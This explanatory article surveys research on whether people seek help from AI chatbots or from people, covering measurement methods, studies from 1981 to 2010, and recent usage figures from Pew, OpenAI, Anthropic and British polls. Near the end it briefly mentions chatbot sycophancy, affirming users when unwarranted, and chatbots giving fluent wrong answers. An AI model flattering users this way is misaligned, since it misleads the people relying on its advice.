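# Asking an AI or Asking a Person: Where People Seek Help and How Far They Rely on Chatbots

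## What does it mean to prefer an AI to a person, and how is that measured?

Help-seeking means turning to a person or a tool for information, advice, practical help or comfort. For a long time, people either asked someone or looked things up. Since late 2022 they have also been able to ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer in conversation at any hour and on almost any subject. Psychologists, computer scientists and pollsters have studied when people would rather ask a chatbot than a person. Their results often seem to contradict each other, mostly because the studies measured different things and compared chatbots with different kinds of people.

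A woman finds a red, ring-shaped rash on her calf on a Saturday night, a week after walking through long grass. She can ask close others (friends, partners or family members), such as her husband or a friend who is a nurse; strangers on a forum; or an expert, such as an out-of-hours doctor. She can also use a search engine or a chatbot. All of these are sources, and she may well try several. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 US adults, in which 73% said they turned to at least three of the seven listed sources at least sometimes for health information. Preferring a chatbot therefore usually means asking it first, or asking it about one part of the problem.

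### Four kinds of help

The woman wants information about what causes a rash like hers and whether the ticks in her area carry Lyme disease. A search engine or a chatbot can tell her without her waking anyone. She also wants advice on whether to go to hospital tonight or wait until Monday. That depends on her age, her other illnesses and how well she copes with uncertainty, so she may want to ask someone who knows her, or someone who is accountable for mistakes. She needs practical help too. Somebody has to look at the back of her leg, drive her to the clinic and write the prescription, and the most a chatbot can do here is draft the message to the surgery. She is also frightened and wants emotional support. She might want that from her husband, or she might type her fears into a chatbot because she dreads making a fuss, which is one of the social drawbacks of asking a person.

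In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people divide their needs in this way. They asked 228 US adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some participants then rated how important various kinds of support would be from a particular person close to them, and the others rated the same kinds of support from an AI system. Participants wanted understanding, care and validation of their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI, and certainty about what to do next somewhat more. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives, which the study grouped as informational support, did not differ significantly.

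Information and advice overlap, and a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) can give both. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what the user intends to do with the answer. Someone who asks for "a good place to start" wants material for her own decision, while someone who asks whether to leave her job wants the chatbot to make the decision. The second request hands over much more judgment, even when the topic is the same.

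### Asking, rating, choosing, remembering, recording

The easiest way to learn what the woman prefers is to ask her. Her answer is a stated preference, meaning what she says she would choose. A questionnaire can offer any option, including a specialist she could never afford, and it can reach thousands of people in a week. But her answer is a prediction of her own behaviour, and such predictions can be far off. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people did short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, and could use a chatbot if they liked. They used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, who only said how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for 33%. On the easier versions, the first group used AI for 38% and the second group chose it for 20%. The alternative to AI in this experiment was working alone, not asking a person, and because the two groups were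 made up of different people, the results can't show which individuals misjudged themselves. The gap is still a reason to be wary of percentages based on what people say they would do.

A choice between two options also doesn't show how strongly someone feels, or whether she wants either. Someone who would rate the chatbot 3 out of 10 and the human 2 counts as choosing the AI, though she would probably rather confide in neither. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose between an AI and a human to share it with. They also asked people to rate separately how comfortable or willing they felt about each.

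People's ratings can also differ from their choices. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had people imagine painful situations and draw a comforting reply from one of two decks, labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first two experiments they showed a small but reliable preference for the human deck, choosing it about 57% and 58% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher. They rated only the replies they drew, so the AI ratings come only from the times they chose AI. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, describes the same split between ratings and choices across the wider literature. Studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which people prefer, depending on whether they measure ratings or choices.

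Economists put more faith in revealed preference, what people choose when the choice has consequences. In the last experiment by Wenger and colleagues, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. They knew they would receive real replies to two of the six, from the source they had picked. A choice also has consequences when one option takes longer. A Harvard summary of research on AI empathy describes an experiment in which people could get an AI reply at once or wait for a human one, and many were willing to wait a substantial time. The weakness of all such experiments is that the researchers decide the options, which seldom include someone the participant knows, such as a husband.

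Surveys of past use ask what people have actually done instead of having them choose from an artificial menu. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% of US adults said they ever use chatbots to search for information, and about one in ten said they use them for emotional support. Answers depend on the question's wording. In two health polls compared by PBS, about three in ten adults told KFF, a health research organisation, that they had sought health information from AI in the past year, while about two in ten told Pew that they get it from chatbots at least sometimes, though the polls were also four months apart. Answers also depend on memory. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people to report their main ways of using chatbots for personal questions, then had software classify about 140,000 messages from their donated histories. Only 12 of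 the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. They tended to overstate how often they asked for help with thinking something through and understate how often they asked what to do. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in how participants and the software applied the categories, though nearly all the participants accepted the software's account as accurate. People seem to recall how much they use chatbots more easily than how they use them. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a thesis from Delft, concludes that self-reports are a workable guide to how much people use ChatGPT, and that logs add information about how they use it and for what.

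Past use also differs from preference in a more basic way, because people use what they can get. The woman may ask a chatbot on Saturday night only because the surgery is shut. A poll by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 59% of people who use AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends or partners) would still rather talk with friends or family.

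Usage records, the stored conversations themselves, don't depend on users' memories. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, paired its survey with an analysis of conversations because survey answers may reflect how users see themselves more than what they do. But records begin only when someone opens the chatbot, so they omit people who never use one and any friend a user called first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation records show what users write next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. For example, the log looks the same whether a user closes the window and drives to the hospital or closes it and goes to bed.

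A further difficulty is that the companies hold most of the records and decide what to publish. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use left out business and education accounts, under-18s, people who were not logged in, and anyone who had opted out of having their chats used for training. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* concedes that the analyses AI labs publish often answer the labs' own questions, and that the public datasets lean towards casual use. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes one attempt at an outside check, the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 consenting users. This dataset is useful but tiny beside the companies' own, and people who agree to share their chats may use AI differently from those who don't.

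### Which human?

"Human" can mean almost anyone in this research, and the result can reverse depending on who it is. In the first three studies by Shi and colleagues, the human was a stranger who was also taking part through a survey platform, and between 63% and 76% of people chose to share their experience with the AI instead. In the fourth study, they asked 981 people about discussing personal issues and did not specify who the human was. At the start, 25.4% said they would choose AI and 82.1% said they would choose a human (these were separate questions, so the figures need not add up to 100%). Shi and colleagues suspect that respondents were picturing friends, relatives or a therapist. That is plausible, but the fourth study also had different participants and a different question, so the identity of the human may not explain the whole reversal.

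Even when the human is a stranger, the comparison with an AI is not always the same. The humans behind Wenger and colleagues' first deck were undergraduate research assistants whom participants would never meet, and participants leaned towards the human. Shi and colleagues offered a live five-minute conversation, and people leaned towards the AI. Shi and colleagues suspect that a conversation makes the prospect of being judged more vivid than a single written reply does.

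Other studies compared AI with stronger human advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot replies with the top-voted comments on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used trained crisis responders as the human comparison in one experiment. Judges rated the AI replies higher in both papers. However, they were reading about somebody else's problem, and in Kumar and colleagues' study they did not know which replies came from a machine. Their ratings are therefore evidence about the text, but much weaker evidence about whom they would turn to with their own problems. Results also varied between AI models. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave better advice than the newer GPT-5 on most of their measures.

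### Preference, trust and reliance

Preferring an AI to a person means wanting to ask the AI instead. Trust is the belief that a source is competent and means well, and reliance is acting on what the source says. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) links trust to a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice even though they had reservations about the system.

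How much people trust chatbots may not match how much they rely on them. Suppose a woman with a rash thinks chatbots make things up. It is midnight and the doctor's line is engaged, so she asks one anyway. It tells her to photograph the rash, draw round its edge in pen and see a doctor if it spreads. She follows the advice because it is easy and she has nothing better. Her neighbour, a retired pharmacist, has tried a chatbot on drug interactions and thinks it excellent, but when something worries him he rings an old colleague because he likes the call. A survey about trust would rank him as the keener user, but only her request for help would appear in a usage log.

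In polls, young adults as a group hold something like her position. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that in February 2026 adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support more than older adults did. In June, Pew found that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness. The people who thought this may not be the ones who use chatbots for emotional support.

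Reliance is hard to observe because people can agree with a chatbot without being influenced by it. If someone has already decided to wait until Monday and the chatbot tells them to wait, its advice may have changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises this problem for studies that count how often people accept an AI's suggestions. Researchers can instead record a person's first estimate, show them the advice, and calculate what fraction of the distance towards it they move, known as the weight of advice. A separate measure is needed for appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and, where possible, checking stated intentions against what people do.

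### Random assignment, preregistration and Cohen's d

People who choose a chatbot differ from people who choose a human, so comparing how satisfied the two groups are afterwards cannot separate the effect of the source from differences between the people who chose it. Random assignment deals with this by making the groups alike on average before the experiment begins. Shi and colleagues first asked people whom they wanted to talk to and then assigned them a partner regardless of the answer, so some who wanted a human got an AI and vice versa. The assignment was not entirely random, because the software moved people to the AI if it could not find them a human partner within three minutes.

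Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and analysis plan, with a date, before they collect the data. This stops them from trying twenty analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Wenger and colleagues did not preregister their first experiment, which was exploratory. In it, people leaned towards human replies but rated AI replies higher. The researchers then preregistered both patterns as predictions and found them again in a new sample, which makes the result much more convincing. Researchers can still depart from a preregistered plan, but readers can see that they did. Ibrahim and colleagues list their departures. For example, they dropped a baseline question from one analysis because it was about chatbots in general, while the later questions were about a specific one.

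Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, two groups rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 and 5.70 on a 7-point scale. Dividing the 0.19-point difference by the standard deviation, a little under one point, gives a d of 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher group will outscore one from the lower group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The difference in how much people wanted emotional support from someone close to them and from an AI had a d of 0.77, which corresponds to about 71 times in 100. When the same people rate both sources, researchers often divide by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two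 ratings instead, so a d from such a study is not strictly comparable with one from separate groups.

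## Before chatbots, did people ask someone or look it up?

People did both, often for the same question. Researchers started comparing the two about forty years before ChatGPT, when people needed help using mainframe computers.

### A survey of computer users in 1981

In the spring of 1981 SHARE, an association of organisations that ran large IBM systems, sent out a questionnaire about getting help at a computer terminal. Respondents described one occasion in the past month when they had needed information, then rated twelve sources they might have used: nine kinds of "online" help (help shown on the screen, such as a stored explanation of a command), printed documentation, another user, and a consultant or supervisor. Winters and Sours (1983), in *An Empirical Study of the Use and Effectiveness of Online Documentation*, analysed the 229 usable replies. Granda, Halstead-Nussloch and Winters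 (1990), in *The Perceived Usefulness of Computer Information Sources*, later used the same replies to compare people with machines as sources of help.

Among respondents who were learning something or solving a problem, about 70% had asked another user, and about 70% had used the most popular kind of online help. Of those who asked another user, 80% rated it effective, compared with 60% of those who used the online help. Getting the answer took 24 minutes when asking a person and 9 minutes when using online help.

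Suppose a programmer has a hundred such problems. Asking a colleague about all of them takes her 2,400 minutes and gets her 80 useful answers, one every 30 minutes. Using the online help takes 900 minutes and gets her 60, one every 15. She does best to try the online help first and ask a colleague when it fails, which takes 9 minutes plus 40% of 24, or about 19 minutes per problem on average. Asking first takes 24 minutes plus 20% of 9, or about 26. Either order leaves the same 8 problems unsolved. Asking first would save her time only if the online help failed more than 70% of the time, even without counting her colleague's time. These figures assume that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, and that problems the online help can't solve are no harder than usual for a colleague. The second assumption probably overstates how well the colleague would do.

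The figures are shaky. The 80% and 60% come from the paper's summary, but its detailed results give 82% and 71%, which strengthens the case for looking first. The gap in effectiveness passed only a lenient statistical test (p = 0.1, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten), and the gap in time just missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Most or all of the respondents were volunteers, and they rated help from memory.

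The kind of problem also mattered. People who only needed to jog their memory took a median of 4 minutes to find the answer, against 17 for people learning something new and 25 for people solving a problem. Online help for a command worked significantly better for the first group than for the other two, but a consultant or supervisor worked about equally well for all three. Granda and colleagues attributed this to four things a person can do: hold a conversation, leave out what the asker doesn't need, explain terms at whatever level she wants, and question her to find out what she has misunderstood. The questionnaire measured none of the four, so this is an interpretation, though a sensible one given what computers offered then. In one version of Pascal, for example, a programmer who forgot to close a comment got an error message about a missing statement. Winters and Sours predicted that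 sources other than people would keep failing learners and problem-solvers until they included all the major elements of a conversation between two people.

### Managers who had a good database

Companies later built databases to store what their employees knew, but employees went on asking each other. Cross and Sproull interviewed 40 managers for *More Than an Answer* (2004), and 38 of them relied heavily on other people although they had a high-quality database, according to *Do your friends make you smarter?* (Evans, Kairam and Pirolli, 2010). An article on the website Ageless Learner describes similar interviews, in which 85% of managers had got information critical to an important project from other people. The remaining 15% were all fairly new to the organisation and had not yet built up a network, so they may have used the database as a substitute for colleagues they didn't know yet.

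Asking managers about an important project probably tilts their answers towards people, because they remember a conversation that rescued a bid and forget the many things they looked up that week. Measuring time spent can give the opposite result. Shah and Sonne (2015), in *Seeking Information in Online Environments*, cite a 2010 study by Robinson in which engineers spent more time with nonhuman sources than with human ones.

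Cross and Sproull identified five things that colleagues supply. If a manager is pricing a bid for a hospital contract, a colleague might tell her what to charge (a solution) or send her to the woman who ran the last bid (a referral). He might point out that the hospital cares more about delivery dates than price (problem reformulation). He might also tell her the plan is sound (validation) and let her say in the meeting that he backs it (legitimation). An up-to-date database can supply solutions and referrals. What the managers got depended on the colleague's expertise, their own expertise and the relationship between them.

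### Search engines against friends

By 2010 people could use search engines to look up almost any subject, or use Facebook and Twitter to ask everyone they knew at once. That year Morris, Teevan and Panovich surveyed 624 Microsoft employees for *What Do People Ask Their Social Networks, and Why?* and found that about half had asked their networks a question this way. The most common reasons for asking friends instead of, or as well as, searching were that they trusted their friends' answers more (24.8%) and that the question called for an opinion (21.5%). Another 15.2% thought a search engine wouldn't work, sometimes without having tried one. Respondents avoided asking their networks about health, money, religion, politics and dating. Health was among the most popular subjects in a 2004 study of search records, so people seem to have used search engines for some of the questions they wouldn't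 ask their friends.

The same researchers ran a small experiment, *A Comparison of Information Seeking Using Search Engines and Social Networks* (2010). Twelve Microsoft employees each posted a question on Facebook and then searched the web until they were satisfied, which took half an hour on average. Eleven of the twelve were happier with what they found by searching. But five of them had no replies from friends by the time they finished, so they were comparing their search results with no answer at all. Over the next three days, the average number of replies rose from 1.4 to 5.5 per person. Eight of the ten people who got replies learned something that their search had missed.

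Some of what participants learned was not on the web. One was planning a trip to Disneyland with a three-year-old, and a friend warned that the Pirates of the Caribbean ride might be too scary. Another asked about climbing in New Zealand and was instead invited to spend the winter climbing in America. Someone who asked about professional development got the reply "I have full confidence in you", which was presumably encouraging but gave no information. One participant said the replies made them comfortable with choices they had already made. Only one participant preferred Facebook to the search engine, because her friends knew her and her daughter.

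Evans and colleagues gave eight people two questions that Google could not easily answer, such as how much oil the United States would save by lowering its speed limit to 55 miles an hour. For one question, participants could use only friends, social networks and other social sites. For the other, they could use only search engines and similar sources. The researchers scored them on thirteen relevant facts, giving more points for facts they had understood and used than for facts they had only read out. Participants scored higher when they searched, averaging 11.1 against 6.8, and took 10 minutes instead of 19. However, everyone did the social task first, so practice may have helped them when they searched, and the scores varied too widely for a study of eight people to establish the size of the difference.

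The recordings of what participants said as they worked are more useful than the scores. Three of the five who posted a question publicly stopped to rethink it while writing. One deleted a first draft and wondered, "what do I really want to be asking?" The public replies were mostly jokes, and several of the friends who wrote them later said they had only wanted to start a conversation. Private messages and calls brought fewer but fuller replies, and all five people who used them stopped afterwards to work out what the answers meant. Asking helped people think even when the friend knew little about oil.

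When people could choose, they mostly searched and sometimes asked someone as well. In *To Search or to Ask* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Hecht and colleagues, 2014), 82 participants could use a search engine, their social network or both. They took 20% of their questions to their network, usually in addition to searching.

### Which questions went to people

Whether people asked someone or looked it up depended heavily on the subject of the question. Shah and Sonne gave 105 people four questions and asked where they would go for help with each. Most would first search the web to find party games or free classes for senior citizens, but would first ask a person for advice on dealing with a new college roommate. Participants were only saying what they would do, and the questions were not their own, but the split is plausible because advice about a roommate depends on what the roommate is like.

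*I still go ask someone I enjoy talking to* (Cyr, Brannon and Connaway, 2021) analysed 145 survey responses from students and scholars in the United States and Britain, collected in 2013 and 2014 for OCLC, a library organisation. People described searches of their own that had gone well and ones they had struggled with, and the researchers recorded which kinds of source respondents mentioned.

| Search described | Mentioned a digital source | Mentioned a person |
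|---|---|---|
| Academic or professional, successful | 62% | 48% |
| Academic or professional, a struggle | 46% | 58% |
| Personal, successful | 32% | 62% |
| Personal, a struggle | 29% | 57% |

Respondents mentioned asking people more often than looking things up, except in academic searches that had gone well. In personal matters this held whether or not the search was a struggle, so difficulty alone does not explain why respondents turned to people. These written accounts may undercount online searches, since someone who googled routinely may not have thought it worth mentioning. When a search had gone well, more experienced scholars mentioned people less often than school pupils did, but there was no clear difference when it had been a struggle. One graduate student sometimes asked a friend or adviser even when he knew where to find the answer, because he enjoyed the conversation, a benefit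 researchers will miss if they count only whether the question was answered.

### How much weight the old studies can bear

Gergle and Hargittai (2018), in *A methodological pilot for gathering data through text-messaging to study question-asking*, criticise this kind of research for looking at one website or device at a time and for recruiting whoever was easy to reach. They tried texting people during the day to ask what their latest question had been and what they did about it. One participant had been out with two friends, trying to remember whether a man's name was Dale Reed. When the friends couldn't tell who was meant, the participant looked up the name on a phone to see a photograph. A study of search engines would have recorded the search but not the conversation that led to it.

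The numbers in the older studies deserve little weight today. The twelve people in the Microsoft experiment were employees of a company that makes a search engine. Even if they had been a random sample of the public, eleven out of twelve would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The mainframe help of 1981 and the Facebook of 2010 also no longer exist in the same form.

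The findings on what people provide are better supported, because studies using different methods found similar benefits among mainframe users, managers, Facebook users and students. People tailored their answers to the asker, helped clarify the question, and offered reassurance and company. Search engines were faster and covered more, but did little of this.

### What a chatbot can supply

Another graduate student in the OCLC survey complained to Cyr and colleagues that typing a question into a search box didn't really get you an answer. He said that ideally you would "ask and receive an answer, just like in human to human interaction", which chatbots made possible less than ten years later.

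A chatbot can do, at least passably, all four things that Granda and colleagues thought gave people the advantage. It can hold a conversation, shorten an explanation, define a term as simply as the user likes, and ask questions to find out what the user has misunderstood, although it may just answer the question as asked. The programmer with the unclosed comment could paste in her code and have the mistake explained in seconds, instead of choosing between 9 minutes of reading and 24 minutes of asking.

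A chatbot can also help with framing, for example by suggesting that the hospital bid is really about delivery dates. But its users may not think as hard as the people who redrafted their questions for friends, since a chatbot will answer a rambling first draft.

Fitting the answer to the user is harder for a chatbot, because it has only what she types and whatever it has stored or can look up about her. It can warn her about the pirates if she mentions that her daughter is three and easily frightened, but the friend gave that warning without having to be told. The chatbot user has to know which facts to mention, and if she knew that, she might not need to ask.

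A chatbot can easily write reassurance, but "I have full confidence in you" means more from someone who has watched you work. Chatbots also tend to affirm what users say even when it isn't warranted, a tendency known as sycophancy. A chatbot's approval doesn't give a manager an ally in the meeting, either. It can provide company by talking all evening, but it can't go climbing with anyone. These limits fit Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people want understanding and care more from someone close to them than from an AI.

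Chatbots therefore fit neither category. They answer roughly as fast as a search engine and respond like a colleague, without taking up a colleague's time or making the user feel she owes a favour (though people often misjudge how others feel about being asked). But they lack an advantage of each older source. A search engine lists pages by different authors, which the user can compare, and two people in the Microsoft experiment preferred searching partly because it seemed less biased than their friends. A chatbot usually merges its material into a single answer, and the user may not open any links it provides. A colleague who doesn't know the answer can say so, which Granda et al. counted as a real saving for the asker, whereas a chatbot may produce a fluent wrong answer.

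## How many people now take their questions to a chatbot?

About half of American adults have used a chatbot. Published estimates of how many American and British adults take personal matters to one range from about one in ten to more than two in five, mostly because pollsters define "personal" differently.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they used one daily (ABC News, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). In Britain, half the population uses AI of some kind every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

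Much of this use is practical. Besides the 42% who search for information with chatbots, Pew found that 38% use them for work tasks, 25% for entertainment and 20% for medical advice. Pew's report gives the 42% as a share of all adults, but ABC News describes these figures as shares of chatbot users, which would make the 42% only about 21% of adults. ABC News also cites a KFF poll in which 29% of Americans said they used AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024.

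### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of conversations from the company's records of personal ChatGPT accounts. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%.

The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. OpenAI (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. "Doing" means having ChatGPT carry out a task, such as drafting a letter, and "expressing" covers the rest. Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

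That 49% includes questions people would not otherwise have put to a person. It covers someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol as well as someone who asks whether to leave her husband. The topics give a better idea of what people are looking for. Practical guidance was the largest at 29%, and more than a third of that was tutoring or teaching. Seeking information, which largely replaces web searches, made up 24.4% of messages outside work, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9%, but that is still about 48 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

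In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) updated the number of users to more than 1 billion. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading topics, and asking was still the largest category outside work. OpenAI bases its topic and category figures on 100,000 messages a month, according to its *Data Dictionary*. That is enough for the main categories, but estimates for rare topics in small places are less reliable.

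Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) deals more directly with the questions people used to take to a friend. The company sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations. It then used software to pick out the conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. The woman with the ring-shaped rash would count if she asked whether to go to hospital tonight, but not if she asked what causes such rashes.

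About 38,000 conversations qualified, or roughly 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about work and careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Guidance on relationships accounted for about one Claude conversation in 140. People mentioned trying other sources, such as family, professionals or websites, in 22% of the guidance conversations. The true share is probably higher, because people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot where else they have looked for help. Some said they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional.

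Claude's users are not typical of the public, or even of chatbot users, and the software will have misclassified some conversations. The 6% also cannot be compared with ChatGPT's 1.9%, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages. A forty-message conversation about a divorce counts once in Anthropic's figures and up to forty times in OpenAI's.

### What the surveys count

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", based on a survey by the polling firm YouGov in May 2026. The term covers anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes: entertaining themselves, sharing thoughts and experiences, getting advice on personal matters, easing loneliness, discussing feelings, role play or romantic chat.

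Of the 27% of online adults who counted as companion users, 66% had used AI to amuse themselves and 38% had asked it for personal advice (Rainie and Husser, 2026). Someone who had used it only for entertainment would still count. The share who had asked for personal advice comes to about 10% of all online adults. By the same arithmetic, about 9% had discussed their feelings with a chatbot and 5% had turned to one when lonely. The 10% is close to Pew's finding that about one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, though the two questions differ.

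British polls vary even more. Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) asked people which of several things they had "ever used AI tools for". Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a poll for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, and Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports one for Uswitch, a price-comparison service. AdviceUK, which represents independent advice services, published *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026).

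| Source | Who and when | What people said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 2,189 online Britons aged 16–75, July 2025 | Ever used AI for advice about personal problems or issues | 18% |
| Social Market Foundation, in Christian Daily International | 2,000 British adults, published October 2026 | Use chatbots for personal guidance | 21% |
| AdviceUK | UK adults, September 2026 | Turned to an AI tool for help with a practical problem, for example over housing, benefits, money or the law | 35% |
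| Uswitch, in Advanced Television | UK adults, published August 2026 | Asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, most often health, money or career | 43% |

AI use probably grew between the first poll and the last, but much of the variation in their results comes from how the questions were worded. Most people would call a falling-out with a sister a personal problem, but fewer would say the same of a question about a pension, which Uswitch counted.

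Surveys give stranger results when they ask about choosing AI over a person. In an October 2025 survey of 750 people in the UK, described by Cambridge's Bennett School (2025), about one in five said they had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship or dating advice over a therapist's or trusted friend's. In an Ipsos survey three months earlier, only 7% said they had ever used AI for advice about romance. "Relationship" covers more than "romance", but it is still hard to believe both figures.

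### Teenagers and young adults

The most careful study of young people is *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, using a panel that recruits households at random. Of the whole sample, including those who had never used a chatbot, 19.2% had at some point asked one for mental health advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A similar survey a year earlier, with slightly different wording, found 13.1%. About four in ten of those who had asked did so at least monthly, which is roughly one young person in twelve.

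Of those who had asked a chatbot, 63.3% had told nobody they were doing it. This figure comes from fewer than 200 people, so it could easily be off by several percentage points. The question was only about disclosing chatbot use, so a girl who had told nobody may still have talked to her mother about her anxiety for months. Chatbot use was also more common among young people who had talked to a clinician about their mental health in the past six months (27.7%) than among the others (about 17%).

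Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), reports that Catch, a South Korean recruitment service, asked 1,110 Gen Z jobseekers in August 2026 whom they turned to first when something worried them. Friends were the most common answer at 31%, followed by AI at 26%, family at 18%, a partner at 13%, a mentor at 5% and a professional counsellor at 4%. AI ranked second partly because the poll split people into five groups but counted AI as one. Taken together, 71% went first to a person. Still, more than six times as many went first to AI as to a professional counsellor, though hardly any of them could have used the technology four years earlier. Whether the same is true of Koreans who are older or have jobs is unknown.

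### How 6% of conversations can fit with a quarter of adults

Elon's figure of 27% is higher than Anthropic's 6% partly because Elon counted entertainment, while Anthropic counted only requests for guidance. The 10% of online adults who had asked for personal advice is a fairer comparison with Anthropic's figure. Even with identical definitions, a survey would normally give the higher number, because its figure is a share of people and Anthropic's is a share of conversations.

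If each of a woman's conversations with a chatbot has a 6% chance of being personal, independent of the others, the chance that none of 40 is personal is 0.94^40, or about 8%. She therefore has about a 92% chance of having had at least one personal conversation, in which case she can truthfully tell a pollster that she has used a chatbot this way. After only 10 conversations, the chance would be about 46%.

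At one conversation a week, she would reach forty in nine months, and most people use chatbots more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. In the Elon survey, 66% of daily chatbot users qualified as companion users, against 49% of those who used chatbots a few times a week and 30% of those who used them a few times a year. Frequent users may also have been more inclined to confide in a chatbot to begin with, so the amount of use need not explain the whole difference.

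The calculation assumes that everyone devotes the same 6% of their conversations to personal matters, but that share varies from person to person. If everyone has the same number of conversations, a quarter of users could devote 24% of theirs to personal questions while the rest never ask one, and the overall share would still be 6%. At the extreme, 6% of users might talk about nothing else. The figure is therefore compatible with anything from 6% of users to nearly all of them asking personal questions. Anthropic's sample can't narrow that range because it has only one conversation per user. Researchers would have to ask people or follow the same accounts over time.

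Surveys of the general public also include people who never use chatbots. If half of adults use chatbots and half of those users have asked one something personal, then a quarter of all adults have done so.

### Who asks

Age makes the biggest difference. In the Elon survey, 36% of online adults under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 were companion users, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those over 65. By that broad definition, use drops at about age 50. The youngest adults are further ahead in polls with narrower questions. In the Social Market Foundation's poll, 42% of Gen Z adults used chatbots for personal guidance, twice the rate for all adults. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, McBain and colleagues found that use rose with age, reaching 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21. Older people are catching up, at least in overall use. OpenAI reports that over-35s sent a growing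 share of ChatGPT messages in nearly every country in the year to mid-2026, based on the ages users gave.

More men than women qualified in the Elon survey (30% against 24%), but the difference comes from entertainment. Multiplying the survey's percentages suggests that about 22% of online men and 14% of online women had used AI to amuse themselves, while about 10% of each had asked it for personal advice. Among the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey, 25.0% of female respondents had asked a chatbot about their mental health, compared with roughly 14% of male respondents. The researchers suggest that this may reflect higher rates of mental health problems among young women.

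In the Elon survey, education made little difference to whether people were companion users (24% of those who had gone no further than high school, against 25% of those with postgraduate degrees). Black and Hispanic adults (31% and 32%) were somewhat more likely to be companion users than white adults (26%). Among companion users, the least sociable were only slightly more likely than the most sociable to have asked for personal advice (43% against 39%), but about twice as likely to have turned to AI when lonely (29% against 15%).

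### When users say AI beats their friends

In the Social Market Foundation's poll, 21% of British adults said they use AI for personal advice. Of those, 54% said it was more helpful than their family and friends, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. The 54% amounts to about 11% of all British adults, and the poll doesn't show how helpful the 79% who don't use AI this way would find it.

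People who don't use chatbots for advice would probably find them less helpful than current users do, because people who like a chatbot's advice keep asking for it and the others stop. Suppose 100 people each try a chatbot once with a personal problem. Twenty-five find it better than their friends and keep using it, while the other 75 go back to their friends. A poll of only current users would show that all of them prefer the chatbot, although three-quarters of those who tried it did not. People who have few friends, or whose friends give poor advice, also have more reason to try a chatbot. The same caution applies to McBain and colleagues' finding that 91.7% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found the advice at least somewhat helpful.

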